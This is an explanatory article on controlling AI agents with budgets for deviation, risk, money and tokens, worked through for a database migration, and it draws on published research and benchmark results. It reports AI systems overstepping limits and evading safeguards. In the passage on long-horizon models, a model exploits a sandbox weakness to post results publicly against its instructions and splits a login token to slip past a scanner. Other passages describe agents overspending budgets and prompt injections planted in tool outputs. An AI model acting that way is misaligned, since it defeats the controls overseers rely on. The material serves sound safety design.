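Correcting the score addresses the cause, since an agent has no reason to use its deviation budget if deviating gains it nothing. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. The KL penalty clearly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one it was unnecessary and ruled out some good policies.

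### Telling the agent its balance

Not telling an agent how much of its deviation budget is left might prevent it from rushing to use up the rest. Existing tests of language models do not show whether this works, because they limit tokens, money or tool calls rather than departures from a plan.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had small open models repair faulty programs. In the main test, each condition covered 136 tasks, run four times each, with a budget of 1,532 tokens. As a placebo, some agents received an unrelated sentence roughly as long as the budget notice.

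| Condition | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced, nothing said | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The models mostly ignored the budget when nothing enforced it. When it was enforced, knowing about it made no clear difference to their success compared with the placebo, and they used about the same number of tokens. The budget allowed only about two attempts at a task, so there was little to plan.

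Larger models respond to a stated budget, but not in the way a good optimiser would. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, and all three spent more when the budget was larger.

| Average spending | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
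| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

On 115 other questions that required an expensive search, GPT-5.4 bought the search at most three times, even when it had ample money. A maximiser would have spent more on these questions and less on the first set.

Models can also state a limit and then break it. In an example from *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an agent wrote that it had to be careful with its 50 credits, then spent 38 on one query. It wrote that little remained, then exceeded the budget with another expensive query. Agents can also spend too little. When shoppers in *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) asked for a basket costing "around" some amount, only 49% of the agents' answers were in the requested range, often because the basket cost too little.

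Training could make agents more consistent. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model at first kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. The model was then shown its remaining budget during training and rewarded for succeeding within it. After this training, it kept to the budget more often and divided it better between turns. If deviation raised the score, similar training might teach an agent to use up its remaining deviation budget, as Cohen and colleagues' teacher nearly did.

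If the balance is hidden, an agent that is running low cannot warn anyone or save its remaining points for a necessary departure. The agent may also work out the balance from refusals and approvals, even if the ledger is kept outside it. An executor that is refused a 20-point shortcut and then allowed a 10-point one knows that it had between 10 and 20 points left before the approval.

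## Charging AI agents for risk before they act

A budget in points works well for delays and misdirected messages, because they can happen any number of times, but it works poorly for a catastrophe. Deducting points after the executor has wiped the customer database achieves nothing, so the company has to budget the chance of that failure in advance. Suppose the managers will accept a 1% chance of losing the database over the whole 40-step plan.

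### Dividing up a 1% chance

For any two steps A and B,

P(A or B fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail)

The last term can't be negative, so the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the two chances. The same argument covers a third step, then a fourth, and eventually all 40:

P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₀

This proves the union bound, which lets the company divide an allowed 1% chance of failure among the steps. An even split allows each step a 0.025% chance. If failures are independent, the true chance that at least one step fails is 0.995%, so the bound is almost exact. It is far too strict if the steps tend to fail together.

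An even split also leaves allowance unused. Reading a record puts the database at almost no risk, while the final switch to the new system may carry a risk of 0.2% no matter how carefully the executor does it. That split rules out the switch even if the other 39 steps use hardly any of their shares.

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, solved this problem for vehicles. They describe a racing driver who wants at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during the race. The driver keeps a safety margin from the walls, and a narrower margin means more risk. On a straight, driving closer to the wall saves no time, but at a corner it shortens the route, so a good driver takes the risk at the corners. Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, finds such a division step by step:

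1. Give every step an equal share of the permitted risk, and convert each share into a safety margin.
2. Plan the best route that stays outside the margins.
3. Wherever the route does not touch the margin, the real risk is below the allowance. Lower the allowance part of the way towards the real risk.
4. Divide the freed allowance equally among the steps where the route does touch the margin, and plan again.

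The algorithm stops when another round would barely improve the route. Suppose four steps of the migration need more than 0.025% each, and the other 36 have a real risk of 0.005% each. If each round closes half the gap between the 36 steps' shares and their real risk, those shares drop to 0.015% each after one round, and the other four rise to 0.115% each. After many rounds the four approach 0.205% each, about eight times an even share, and the total is still 1%.

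No round makes the plan worse, because lowering an unused allowance doesn't change the route, and raising the others only adds options. The algorithm can still stop short of the best division. A second paper by Ono and Williams, *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proves that for linear systems with normally distributed disturbances the search is convex, so any division that no small change can improve is the best one overall. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* extends the idea to several agents that share one limit on a mission's risk and divide it through a kind of market.

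Ono and Williams tested the first version on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the seabed of Monterey Bay with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. Their planner could calculate the risk of each step from the vehicle's dynamics and an assumed spread of tides and currents. The company has no comparable formula for the chance that an executor wipes a database.

Researchers running clinical trials divide a permitted chance of error over time in much the same way. Each time they check the results, they have another chance to mistake luck for a benefit. With a method called alpha-spending, they fix the total chance of a false positive in advance, say 5%, and allot part of it to each check, such as 1% halfway through and 4% at the end.

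### Paying at the moment of action

The union bound also works when nobody knows in advance how many risky steps there will be. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies it to agents that create other agents. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a live service may start helpers to find the fault and draft a fix, and those helpers may start their own. Most of them work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where they cannot cause the harm in question. Eventually one asks for permission to change the live service.

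Wang's method, Progressive Risk Vesting, puts the permitted chance of catastrophe into escrow at the start and deducts from it only when an agent leaves the sandbox to take an irreversible action. A governor outside the agents first checks each request against fixed rules about permissions and destinations. It then estimates an upper limit on the chance of harm. If the escrow can cover that amount, the governor deducts it and authorises one specific action, both in a single transaction. Rejected requests aren't charged. Once an action has begun, the governor doesn't refund the charge even if all goes well, and it charges again for another attempt. Human approval doesn't waive the charge.

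Let δ be the escrow, Hᵢ the event that action i causes a catastrophe, and aᵢ its charge. The method needs two conditions. The charges must never add up to more than δ, and each must be high enough given everything the governor knew beforehand:

P(Hᵢ | history before action i) ≤ aᵢ

The chance of any catastrophe in the whole run is then at most δ. The proof takes three lines:

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ Σ P(Hᵢ)
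= Σ E[P(Hᵢ | history before action i)]
≤ E[Σ aᵢ] ≤ δ

The first line is the union bound. The second rewrites each chance as an average over all histories that could have led to the action. The third replaces each conditional chance with its charge, and the charges never exceed the escrow. The proof doesn't require the agents to be independent or the number of actions to be fixed, so each action may depend on the results of earlier ones, as with a privacy filter.

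An agent can search more widely if it is charged for acting rather than for each helper it creates. With an escrow of 5% and a charge of 1%, an agent charged at creation can try only five candidate fixes. If it is charged only for the fix it deploys, it can compare as many as its computing budget allows. Wang simulated this with 200,000 random episodes, using half to choose the best number of candidates and half to measure the result. Each candidate had a hidden quality and a noisy score, and the agent deployed the one with the highest score. The best number was five with charging at creation and 14 with charging at deployment. After subtracting a small amount for each candidate, the average result was 5.75% better with charging at deployment. Wang stresses that these synthetic tests do not measure the safety of real agents.

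The advantage depends on what the sandbox allows. If a helper can read customers' private data while researching, and the company fears a leak, then reading that data is itself an action and needs a charge.

### Right on average, wrong after selection

The proof assumes the charges are correct, but a monitor that is right on average may not supply correct charges. In Wang's counterexample, half of the candidates are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2r. A monitor that can't tell the two halves apart reports r for each candidate, which is correct on average. But if the parent agent can tell them apart and sends only the risky half forward for action, each candidate it sends has a 2r chance of causing harm.

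With r at 1% and an escrow of 5%, the governor would approve five actions at 1% each. If all five came from the risky half and their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6%. The parent may send these actions without intending to deceive. It may pass on the difficult cases because they need special permission, or the riskier fixes may score higher. An agent that searches hard for good scores would, in effect, also search for actions whose risk the monitor has underestimated. Each layer of agents can repeat the filtering. The estimate therefore has to hold for the actions that reach the governor, given whatever information was used to send them there. Wang suggests calibrating it under the same routing that the agents will use in practice, but does not show how to learn a valid estimate.

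Better components can't make up for unlimited delegation. In Wang's model of an endless run, each agent with authority to act creates candidates, some of which also receive authority. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in the resulting tree, for two levels of risk per acting agent. The middle figure in the last column comes from Wang's approximate formula.

| New acting agents per acting agent | Risk of 0.5% each | Risk of 0.001% each |
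|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

An agent that considers three candidates and authorises one in five is in the first row, since 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and its line of acting agents soon dies out. In the last row, the tree has about a 51% chance of growing forever, and in an endless tree even a tiny risk per agent eventually produces a catastrophe. Real runs end, and real agents do not fail independently, so Wang offers the model only as a diagnostic. The escrow would hold the risk to δ in all three rows, but in the last row it would have to refuse most requests.

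### One account for fifty buyers

The chance of a catastrophe is hard to estimate, and many irreversible actions lose money instead. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose charging a whole fleet of agents for the loss that would remain after every refund, cancellation and repair. The charge is the 95th percentile of that loss, which makes it a value at risk, the measure used to set limits on a bank's trading desks. Cancelling a draft order costs little or nothing, while signing a long contract may cost most of the contract's value.

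When an agent requests an action, the system *reserves* the amount to be charged so no other agent can use it. The system *confirms* the reservation when the action goes through. If the agent abandons the action or a refund succeeds, the system *cancels* the charge and returns the amount to the budget. A hotel does much the same when it blocks a deposit on a guest's card.

The accounts are nested: each agent has one, its workflow has another, and the company has a third. A reservation must fit in all three. Suppose an agent has $40,000 left, its workflow has $15,000 and the company has $100,000. The system rejects a purchase with a charge of $20,000 because the charge exceeds what the workflow has left. Because the system checks and reserves in one indivisible operation, two agents cannot both reserve the workflow's last $15,000.

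The system, not the agent, sets the risk charge for each action. It identifies the action from the tool, the web address and the form of the request, and later from the receipt, so a compromised agent can't declare a non-refundable payment refundable. If the system doesn't recognise an action, it uses the highest charge that could apply.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it could buy, and the company would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss over 1,000 rounds. The charge was 52% of an order's value, while the average unrecoverable loss was 25%. An order for $20,000 therefore reserved $10,400 but lost only $5,000 on average. Partway through, a warning of rising prices made every agent 100 times more likely to buy in each of the next 50 rounds.

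When the simulation checked each purchase only on its own, it approved all of them, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Multiplying the per-step limit by the number of agents predicts this overrun, since fifty maximum orders cost $2.5 million, of which $625,000 would be unrecoverable on average. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the limit.

| Agents | Loss with checks on single purchases | Loss with the shared budget |
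|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 200 | 9.7 times the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 1,000 | 48 times the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |

The figure of 48 sounds worse than it is, because the company's limit stayed at $250,000 while the fleet grew 20-fold, from 50 to 1,000. If the limit had grown with the fleet, the factor would have stayed at about 2.4 instead of rising to 20 × 2.4 = 48. The budget's 0.48 is the average loss of 25% divided by the charge of 52%, so cautious charges leave about half of the company's tolerance unused.

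Two attempts to control risk without charging for it in advance failed. In one, a circuit breaker stopped the fleet once recorded losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were recorded immediately, and at 2.2 times when they were recorded 50 rounds late. In another test, attackers split $1.5 million of transfers into orders small enough to pass the individual checks, and all of it went through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however finely they split the transfers. Also capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced that to $200,000.

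### What the budget costs in useful work

The budget allowed all routine purchases before the price warning but only 14% of the rush that followed. After the rush, ordinary purchases also had to wait until the budget was next renewed. A larger budget allows more purchases, but when the budget was twice the tolerated loss, 33% of runs exceeded the limit.

Nested accounts limit the damage that one runaway workflow does to others. Without them, another workflow completed only 48% of its purchases because the runaway one had used up the shared budget. With a sub-budget of 60% of the total, it completed 89%.

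The company can also approve urgent purchases after the budget has run out. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, a human or other authority creates a separate exception account and charges the purchase there, leaving the cap unchanged. With up to 50 such approvals per window, the fleet completed 93% of its purchases after the rush but lost an additional $75,000. Their test for an overrun excludes approved losses, so a run can lose more than $250,000 and still count as within the limit. Wang's governor, by contrast, charges approved actions to the same escrow as other actions.

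Attackers can also exploit the renewal of a budget. When they spread a campaign over three windows, the budget refilled each time and 72% of the campaign went through. Adding a cap for the whole period, at 1.5 times the tolerated loss, either stopped ordinary work too or made no difference. Letting a record of risk fade gradually is no safer than resetting it. Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker then only has to wait, and that the necessary wait does not grow with the length of the run.

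### When the charges are wrong

The ledger can guarantee that declared charges stay within the budget, but whether real losses also stay within it depends on the charges. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler made the charges fail in several ways.

| Fault in the charges | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Half the correct charge | 32% |
| Attackers get final transfers labelled refundable | 77% |
| The rush itself makes purchases harder to recover | 59% |
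| The same, with new prices five rounds into the rush | 39% |

Overcharging does less harm than undercharging and is easier to spot. At four times the correct charge, the agents could carry out only 5%, by value, of the purchases they proposed, and somebody would soon complain. Nobody would complain about undercharging until it led to losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that charges should err on the high side.

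The third fault resembles the badly set machine that makes every steel plate too thick. The charges were based on the company recovering 75% of a purchase on average, whatever the other agents were doing. The price rise cut the average recovery to 25%, so purchases lost 75% of their value but were charged only 52%. New prices help only if they come almost immediately, and introducing them after ten rounds was no better than leaving the old ones in place. By then the rush, at about 2.5 orders per round, has probably used up most of the remaining budget.

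To see whether real agents act together like this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, the task largely determined which payments agents made, what they deleted and which messages they sent. In AgentDojo, researchers plant malicious instructions in the material that agents read. A single planted instruction led agents working on different tasks to take the same outside action in 84% of runs on average, and in at least 48% for every instruction examined.

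These records support the assumption that agents often act alike. They do not show that the resulting losses become harder to recover at the same time, the assumption that caused the damage in the simulation. The simulation also had no refunds, so it did not test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling.

Setting separate risk charges for different actions is still worthwhile when the charges are right. In a mix of refundable and final purchases, it let agents carry out 1.8 times as much by value as they could under a cap on the face value of orders. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the two types of purchase became more alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept that value at risk may be the wrong measure and point to expected shortfall as an alternative.

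### Estimating the worst outcomes of the next step

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* is one of the few methods that researchers have tested on language models under attack. To estimate the risk of a step, it samples 200 possible outputs and gives each a risk score. The score is based on fixed rules that check for warning signs such as passwords, payments and outside addresses, and on the judgement of a second model, GPT-5 mini. The estimate is the average score of the worst 5% or so of outputs, with most weight on the very worst. If neither the step nor any of three alternatives fits within the shared budget of 20 units, the agent gives a safe standard reply and stops.

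The main test used four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on Agent Security Bench. The malicious instruction is in the user's request in a direct attack and in a tool's output in an indirect one. The last two rows average the paper's results for each model.

| Version | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Full method | 45.2% | 29.7% |
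| Ordinary average in place of the worst outcomes | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| No budget | 85.5% | 55.0% |

Without attacks, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, 63.6% against 61.8%. The third row suggests that averaging over all outcomes hides the few that matter. The fourth row shows that the method needs its budget, but because the budget is the only part that blocks anything, this result can't show that a shared budget works better than a separate limit on each step.

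On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the method cut successful attacks from 47.5% to 3.9%. The paper reports that the method wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless cases. However, that figure equals the share of tasks the agent failed for any reason, and the undefended agent, which flags nothing, scores 43.3% on the same measure, so it is unclear how often the budget blocks harmless actions. With the sampling, a run takes 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended one.

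The remaining 45% attack success rate would be far too high for a single migration. An attacker may also be able to fool the keyword rules and language model that produce the risk estimates.

### A guaranteed rate is not a guaranteed total

The penalty method of Overman and Bayati, which becomes stricter after each bad outcome and looser after each good one, comes with a proof that works even against an adversary. After n actions,

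average rate of bad outcomes ≤ α + C/n

Here α is the target, and C is a constant that depends on how strict the method has to become before it always chooses the safe option and how fast it gets there. Multiplying by n gives a limit on the total:

number of bad outcomes ≤ αn + C

With a target of 5%, the first term allows two bad outcomes in 40 actions and 20 in 400, while Wang's δ covers the whole run regardless of its length. However, a fixed escrow eventually runs out and the agent has to stop, whereas an agent with a guaranteed rate can continue for years. A rate therefore suits small, repairable mistakes in ongoing work, such as badly sorted support tickets. To guard against losing a database, the company needs a limit on total risk across the run.

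The constant matters in short runs. Overman and Bayati also tested their method on a text adventure in which the agent could lie, steal or betray other characters to get ahead. Over 100 steps with a target of 5%, violations averaged 6.2%, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent. They suggest that 100 steps were too few for the effect of the constant to fade, and a migration of 40 steps would be even shorter.

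### What current products limit

Commercial tools already enforce cumulative budgets on agents, but they count money, tokens and steps. Many intercept each request from the agent to the language model, along with the key that identifies who pays for it. Microsoft compares several of them in a post about its own tool, TokenOps.

| Product | What it caps | Account holder |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Money | Project or user |
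| Portkey | Money | Key, workspace or provider |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Money | User, team, app, model or provider |
| LangGraph, CrewAI | Steps | Run |
| TokenOps | Money, steps and simultaneous calls | Run, type of agent or group of users |

The first three products check single requests and total the spending for each account. If a team has $2,000 a month, one agent stuck in a loop can spend $1,500 without breaking any limit, leaving $500 for the other agents. A cap on steps does apply to the run, but a single step can use thousands of tokens. Microsoft has an interest in making its competitors look limited, and its own references include LiteLLM documentation on budgets for agent sessions, so the table may understate what LiteLLM can do.

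Even a budget for the run can fail if the agents do not share a ledger. In an early version of TokenOps, a research agent and a summarising agent worked on the same run with a cap of $2. Each counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 and still pass every check. Microsoft moved the count to a shared ledger. TokenOps now calculates the most the next call could cost and, if that exceeds the remaining budget, shortens the answer or stops the run. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model. By default, however, it reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared one just after each call. This is faster than checking the shared ledger before each call, but agents running in parallel could briefly overspend.

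In 27 test runs, average spending fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. Microsoft acknowledges that these limits cannot be used to determine whether an answer is correct.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*. It recommends separate limits for each reasoning cycle, task and day, and tells developers to check them before a call instead of sending an alert afterwards. It also recommends capping tool calls per session and slowing agents down as the daily budget runs low, so that only runaway sessions stop altogether. Developers have to set up these controls themselves, and AWS advises putting the checks outside the agent's control loop so that a manipulated prompt can't switch them off.

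All of these limits would stop an executor that retried a failed transfer all night, but deleting a customer's record on the first attempt, in a call that cost a fraction of a cent, would not trigger any of them.

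## A budget for departures from an approved plan, worked through

A cap on departures from the plan would cover what limits on money, tokens and steps do not, but it is worth building only if agents stray over long runs. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether they do.

### Drift in long runs

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. All the agents they tested drifted more when the task was long, required them to adapt and put them under pressure.

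In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated their stock-trading test with newer models. The agent runs a fund and is told to maximise profit, while under pressure from news and messages to buy low-emission stocks instead. If it invests all its money, its drift score is the share invested in stocks that do not serve the goal. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several drifted too. In the longest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Each of these new purchases would have passed an individual check, although the fund still partly served the wrong goal.

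Errors can carry forward in the same way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with planted wrong answers in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B almost never failed on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. A single wrong addition also makes later totals wrong, even if every later addition is right. Models that reason before they answer did much better. Earlier mistakes did not lead them into new ones, and GPT-5 could work through more than 2,100 additions in a single turn.

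In office work the losses are larger. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields. Each edit came with its inverse, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect editor would end with the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost 25% of the content on average. Short tests predicted the total loss poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after twenty GPT-5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. Newer models may do better, since scores had risen quickly between generations.

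However, the damage mostly came from a few large failures. Depending on the model, 81% to 97% of the loss came from edit pairs that each lost at least ten percentage points. A budget that adds up small deviations would target the smaller part of this problem.

Agents also depart from plans they have written themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then act freely. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 12% to 68% of runs carried out all the planned steps in order, even though extra actions didn't count against them. For plans of more than ten steps, the highest rate was 33% and several were zero, though few plans were that long. These figures measure how often agents departed from their plans, but not whether the departures did harm.

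OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes departures by a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, in line with the instructions of the project it was working on. On another task, a scanner blocked an attempt that contained a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it while the program ran. OpenAI paused internal use and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can halt it.

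OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve, but it does not report how often this happened. Its examples support monitoring sequences more than setting a budget. The two halves of the token do not add up to a large total on any measure, so a ledger would have caught the trick only if somebody had recognised what the halves were for.

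### Ways to measure a departure

The most direct measure counts the steps that an executor skips, adds or replaces. If the plan is "back up, copy, check, switch" and the executor does "copy, check, notify, switch", it has skipped one step and added one, so the count is 2. Computer scientists call the smallest number of such changes the edit distance.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, used fractions instead to score 21,120 runs by coding agents. Their standard plan had four phases: find the fault, reproduce it, patch the code and validate the patch. The score is

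compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, and order is the share that occur in the planned sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that appear in the plan, the run or both, so it falls when the agent adds unplanned phases. An agent that finds the fault, patches it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, and the geometric mean of the three is 0.63.

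Scope is a separate question. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes four ways an agent can exceed it: using more data, using tools for other purposes, affecting more people or things, and leaving something running after a one-off task.

The company can also compare the final database with the one the plan should have produced. The comparison needs rules for which differences matter. For recipes, Laban and colleagues based 40% of the score on ingredients, 40% on cooking steps and 20% on tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowered the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms did not. General-purpose similarity measures, including a judgement by GPT-5.4, agreed only moderately with these tailored scores.

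An executor can keep any of these measures low and still change the outcome.

| Measure | What the executor could still do |
|---|---|
| Steps skipped, added or replaced | Run every planned check in a way that checks nothing |
| Resources outside the scope | Write wrong values into the permitted tables |
| Difference in the end state | Email customer data to an outsider and leave the database perfect |

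The company must also decide whether repairs reduce the deviation counted against the budget. Menon and colleagues chose a score that returns to zero when the agent recovers, whereas a cumulative total never falls. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) models drift as a level that rises at a steady rate α and shrinks in proportion to its size at a rate γ, so on average it settles at α/γ. Suppose the executor adds 0.5 points of deviation at each step and repairs a quarter of whatever is outstanding. The level settles at 2 points, while the cumulative total reaches 20 points over 40 steps. The level is the better measure when faults do no harm before the executor repairs them, but the total is safer if somebody may act on the wrong data in the meantime.

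### Four accounts for the migration

The company's single cap of 40 points counted delays and lost records together. A more careful design uses four separate budgets for the 40-step migration and keeps a fifth of each in reserve. The amounts here are only examples.

| Account | What the ledger charges | Cap | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | All spending, planned or not | €200 | €40 |
| Records altered outside the plan | Each record changed in a way the plan does not call for | 50 | 10 |
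| Chance of irreversible loss | Every risky step, planned or not | 1% | 0.2% |
| Plan deviation | Each departure from a planned step | 10 points | 2 points |

On this new scale, skipping or replacing a step counts for 1 point. Adding a step, or carrying one out differently from its description, counts for 0.5. No single step may count for more than 1 point. A monitor outside the executor keeps the ledger, and the whole run pauses when any account reaches its limit.

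Suppose the executor deviates slightly from the plan at each of the 40 steps. Each deviation of 0.5 points is within the per-step limit, but together they total 20 points. With a budget of 10, the run stops after step 20, or after step 16 if the reserve is held back. This depends on adding the deviations directly. The root-sum-square of all 40 is only 3.2, so a ledger that used it would never have stopped the run.

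| Points used | Step in this run | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | The monitor warns the managers, and the run continues |
| 8 | 16 | The executor pauses at a checkpoint, and the managers decide whether to release the reserve |
| 10 | 20 | The executor stops until the managers have approved a new plan |

A checkpoint is a stage where stopping does no damage. In the migration, checkpoints might come after every fourth step, when no record is half moved and the old system still works. If the executor's total reaches 8 points between checkpoints, it can draw on the reserve for departures needed to reach the next one safely.

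The managers then need to know what the executor has changed. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) proposes searching backwards through the log for the most recent run of steps that match the agent's task, then listing everything the agent wrote after that run. In this example the search would go back to the start, because every step departed from the plan. A planner separate from the executor drafts a new plan from the current state of the database. As in Drexler's open agency, independent critics examine the draft, and a poorly explained draft is a good candidate for rejection.

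### One wrong assumption behind every step

Suppose the old system writes 3 April as 04/03, and whoever wrote the plan thought the day came first. The executor follows the plan exactly and turns the date into 4 March. It has used no deviation points and altered no records outside the plan, but thousands of dates are wrong. The budget doesn't prevent this because it measures only how far the executor departs from the plan, and here the plan itself is wrong.

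If the plan has the right dates but the executor misreads them, each transfer is a small departure from the plan, and the budget stops the run at step 16 or 20. This keeps the recorded deviation to at most 10 points, but it helps only if the monitor detects the misreading. A monitor built on the same model as the executor may make the same mistake. Even if the monitor detects the error, the executor will already have converted the earlier records wrongly.

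At the first checkpoint, it would be quicker to check a sample of records against the old system and have someone who knows the customers read the dates. If a fault affects 10% of the records, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one faulty record.

### Work handed to sub-agents

If the executor divides the transfers among four sub-agents and gives each a copy of its 10-point budget, together they can depart from the plan by 40 points. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes earlier work that prevents this by making the budget an object that a program can hand over but cannot copy. Instead of copying its budget, the executor could give each sub-agent 2 points, for a total of 8. One sub-agent may then run out while another has points to spare, so unused points should return to the executor.

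*Agent Contracts* (2026) tested a rule of this kind for tokens with three agents that researched and wrote reports. In 50 trials, the budgets handed out never exceeded the total. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. The rule didn't keep the agent within the budget it received, presumably because the system counted tokens only after the agent had used them.

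The ledger can guarantee that the migration's recorded total is at most 10 points if two conditions hold. The first is that no sub-agent can bypass the ledger. The second is that the ledger, like Wang's escrow, deducts the points for each action before the action starts and never refunds them, even if a sub-agent crashes midway.

A sum also misses harm from combinations of permitted actions. One sub-agent might be allowed to read payment details and another to send progress reports to an outside contractor. If the two exchange notes, the reports may disclose the details even though neither agent has departed from its plan. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a shared record of the sensitive data each agent has seen, so that a rule can block the report to the contractor. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

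A sub-agent that inherits a long history may also inherit the drift in it, as the newer models inherited drift from GPT-4o-mini. Giving the sub-agent only the approved plan and its own task, without the executor's full log, might reduce this risk, though Menon and colleagues did not test this.

### One small, decisive departure

Suppose step 8 of the plan is to restore the backup on a test machine and confirm that it works. The executor only confirms that the backup file exists, which uses 0.5 points. It does everything else as planned, including deleting the old database at step 40. If the new copy is faulty and the backup cannot be restored, the records are lost, even though the executor has used only 0.5 of its 10 points.

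The deviation budget does not guarantee any limit on harm in this case, because its points measure distance from the plan, not consequences. The account for irreversible loss can limit the risk if the monitor re-estimates the danger of the deletion using what happened at step 8. It might estimate a 0.1% chance of permanent loss with a tested backup but 2% without one, which is over the cap, and so refuse the deletion. The chance of such a loss over the whole run is then at most 1%, provided none of the estimates is too low. The company could also allow no deviation on certain steps, so that skipping the backup test stops the run immediately.

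Earlier steps can make an ordinary action dangerous. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. The method keeps a compact summary of the run so far and uses it to estimate the danger of the next action. In tests on unsafe long runs, it intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time. It learned from labelled examples of dangerous runs, so it may do less well with other kinds of danger.

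### Replanning that refills the budget

If each newly approved plan comes with a new budget of 10 points, the executor that deviates by 0.5 per step pauses after steps 16 and 32 and then finishes. Its deviations from the successive plans total 20 points, but no ledger exceeds 8. With k new plans, the total can reach 10 × (k + 1). An agent that gains from deviation would have a reason to ask for new plans often.

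Each new plan can also remove earlier departures from the measurement. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) presents a method for evaluating agents that prompts a language model to list the deviations up to the first change of plan, then those up to the next. Treating each stretch separately is reasonable for judging whether an agent follows its current plan, but it does not show how far the agent has moved from the original.

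The company can close this gap by keeping the original plan on file and charging for the changes between one plan and the next. Edit distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

distance(original, final) ≤ distance(original, second plan) + distance(second plan, final)

The distance from the original plan is at most the sum of the separate changes. Suppose the executor has used 8 points by step 16, and the new plan changes 3 of the remaining 24 steps, which adds 3 points. The total of 11 exceeds the cap, so the managers have to raise it openly before the run can continue.

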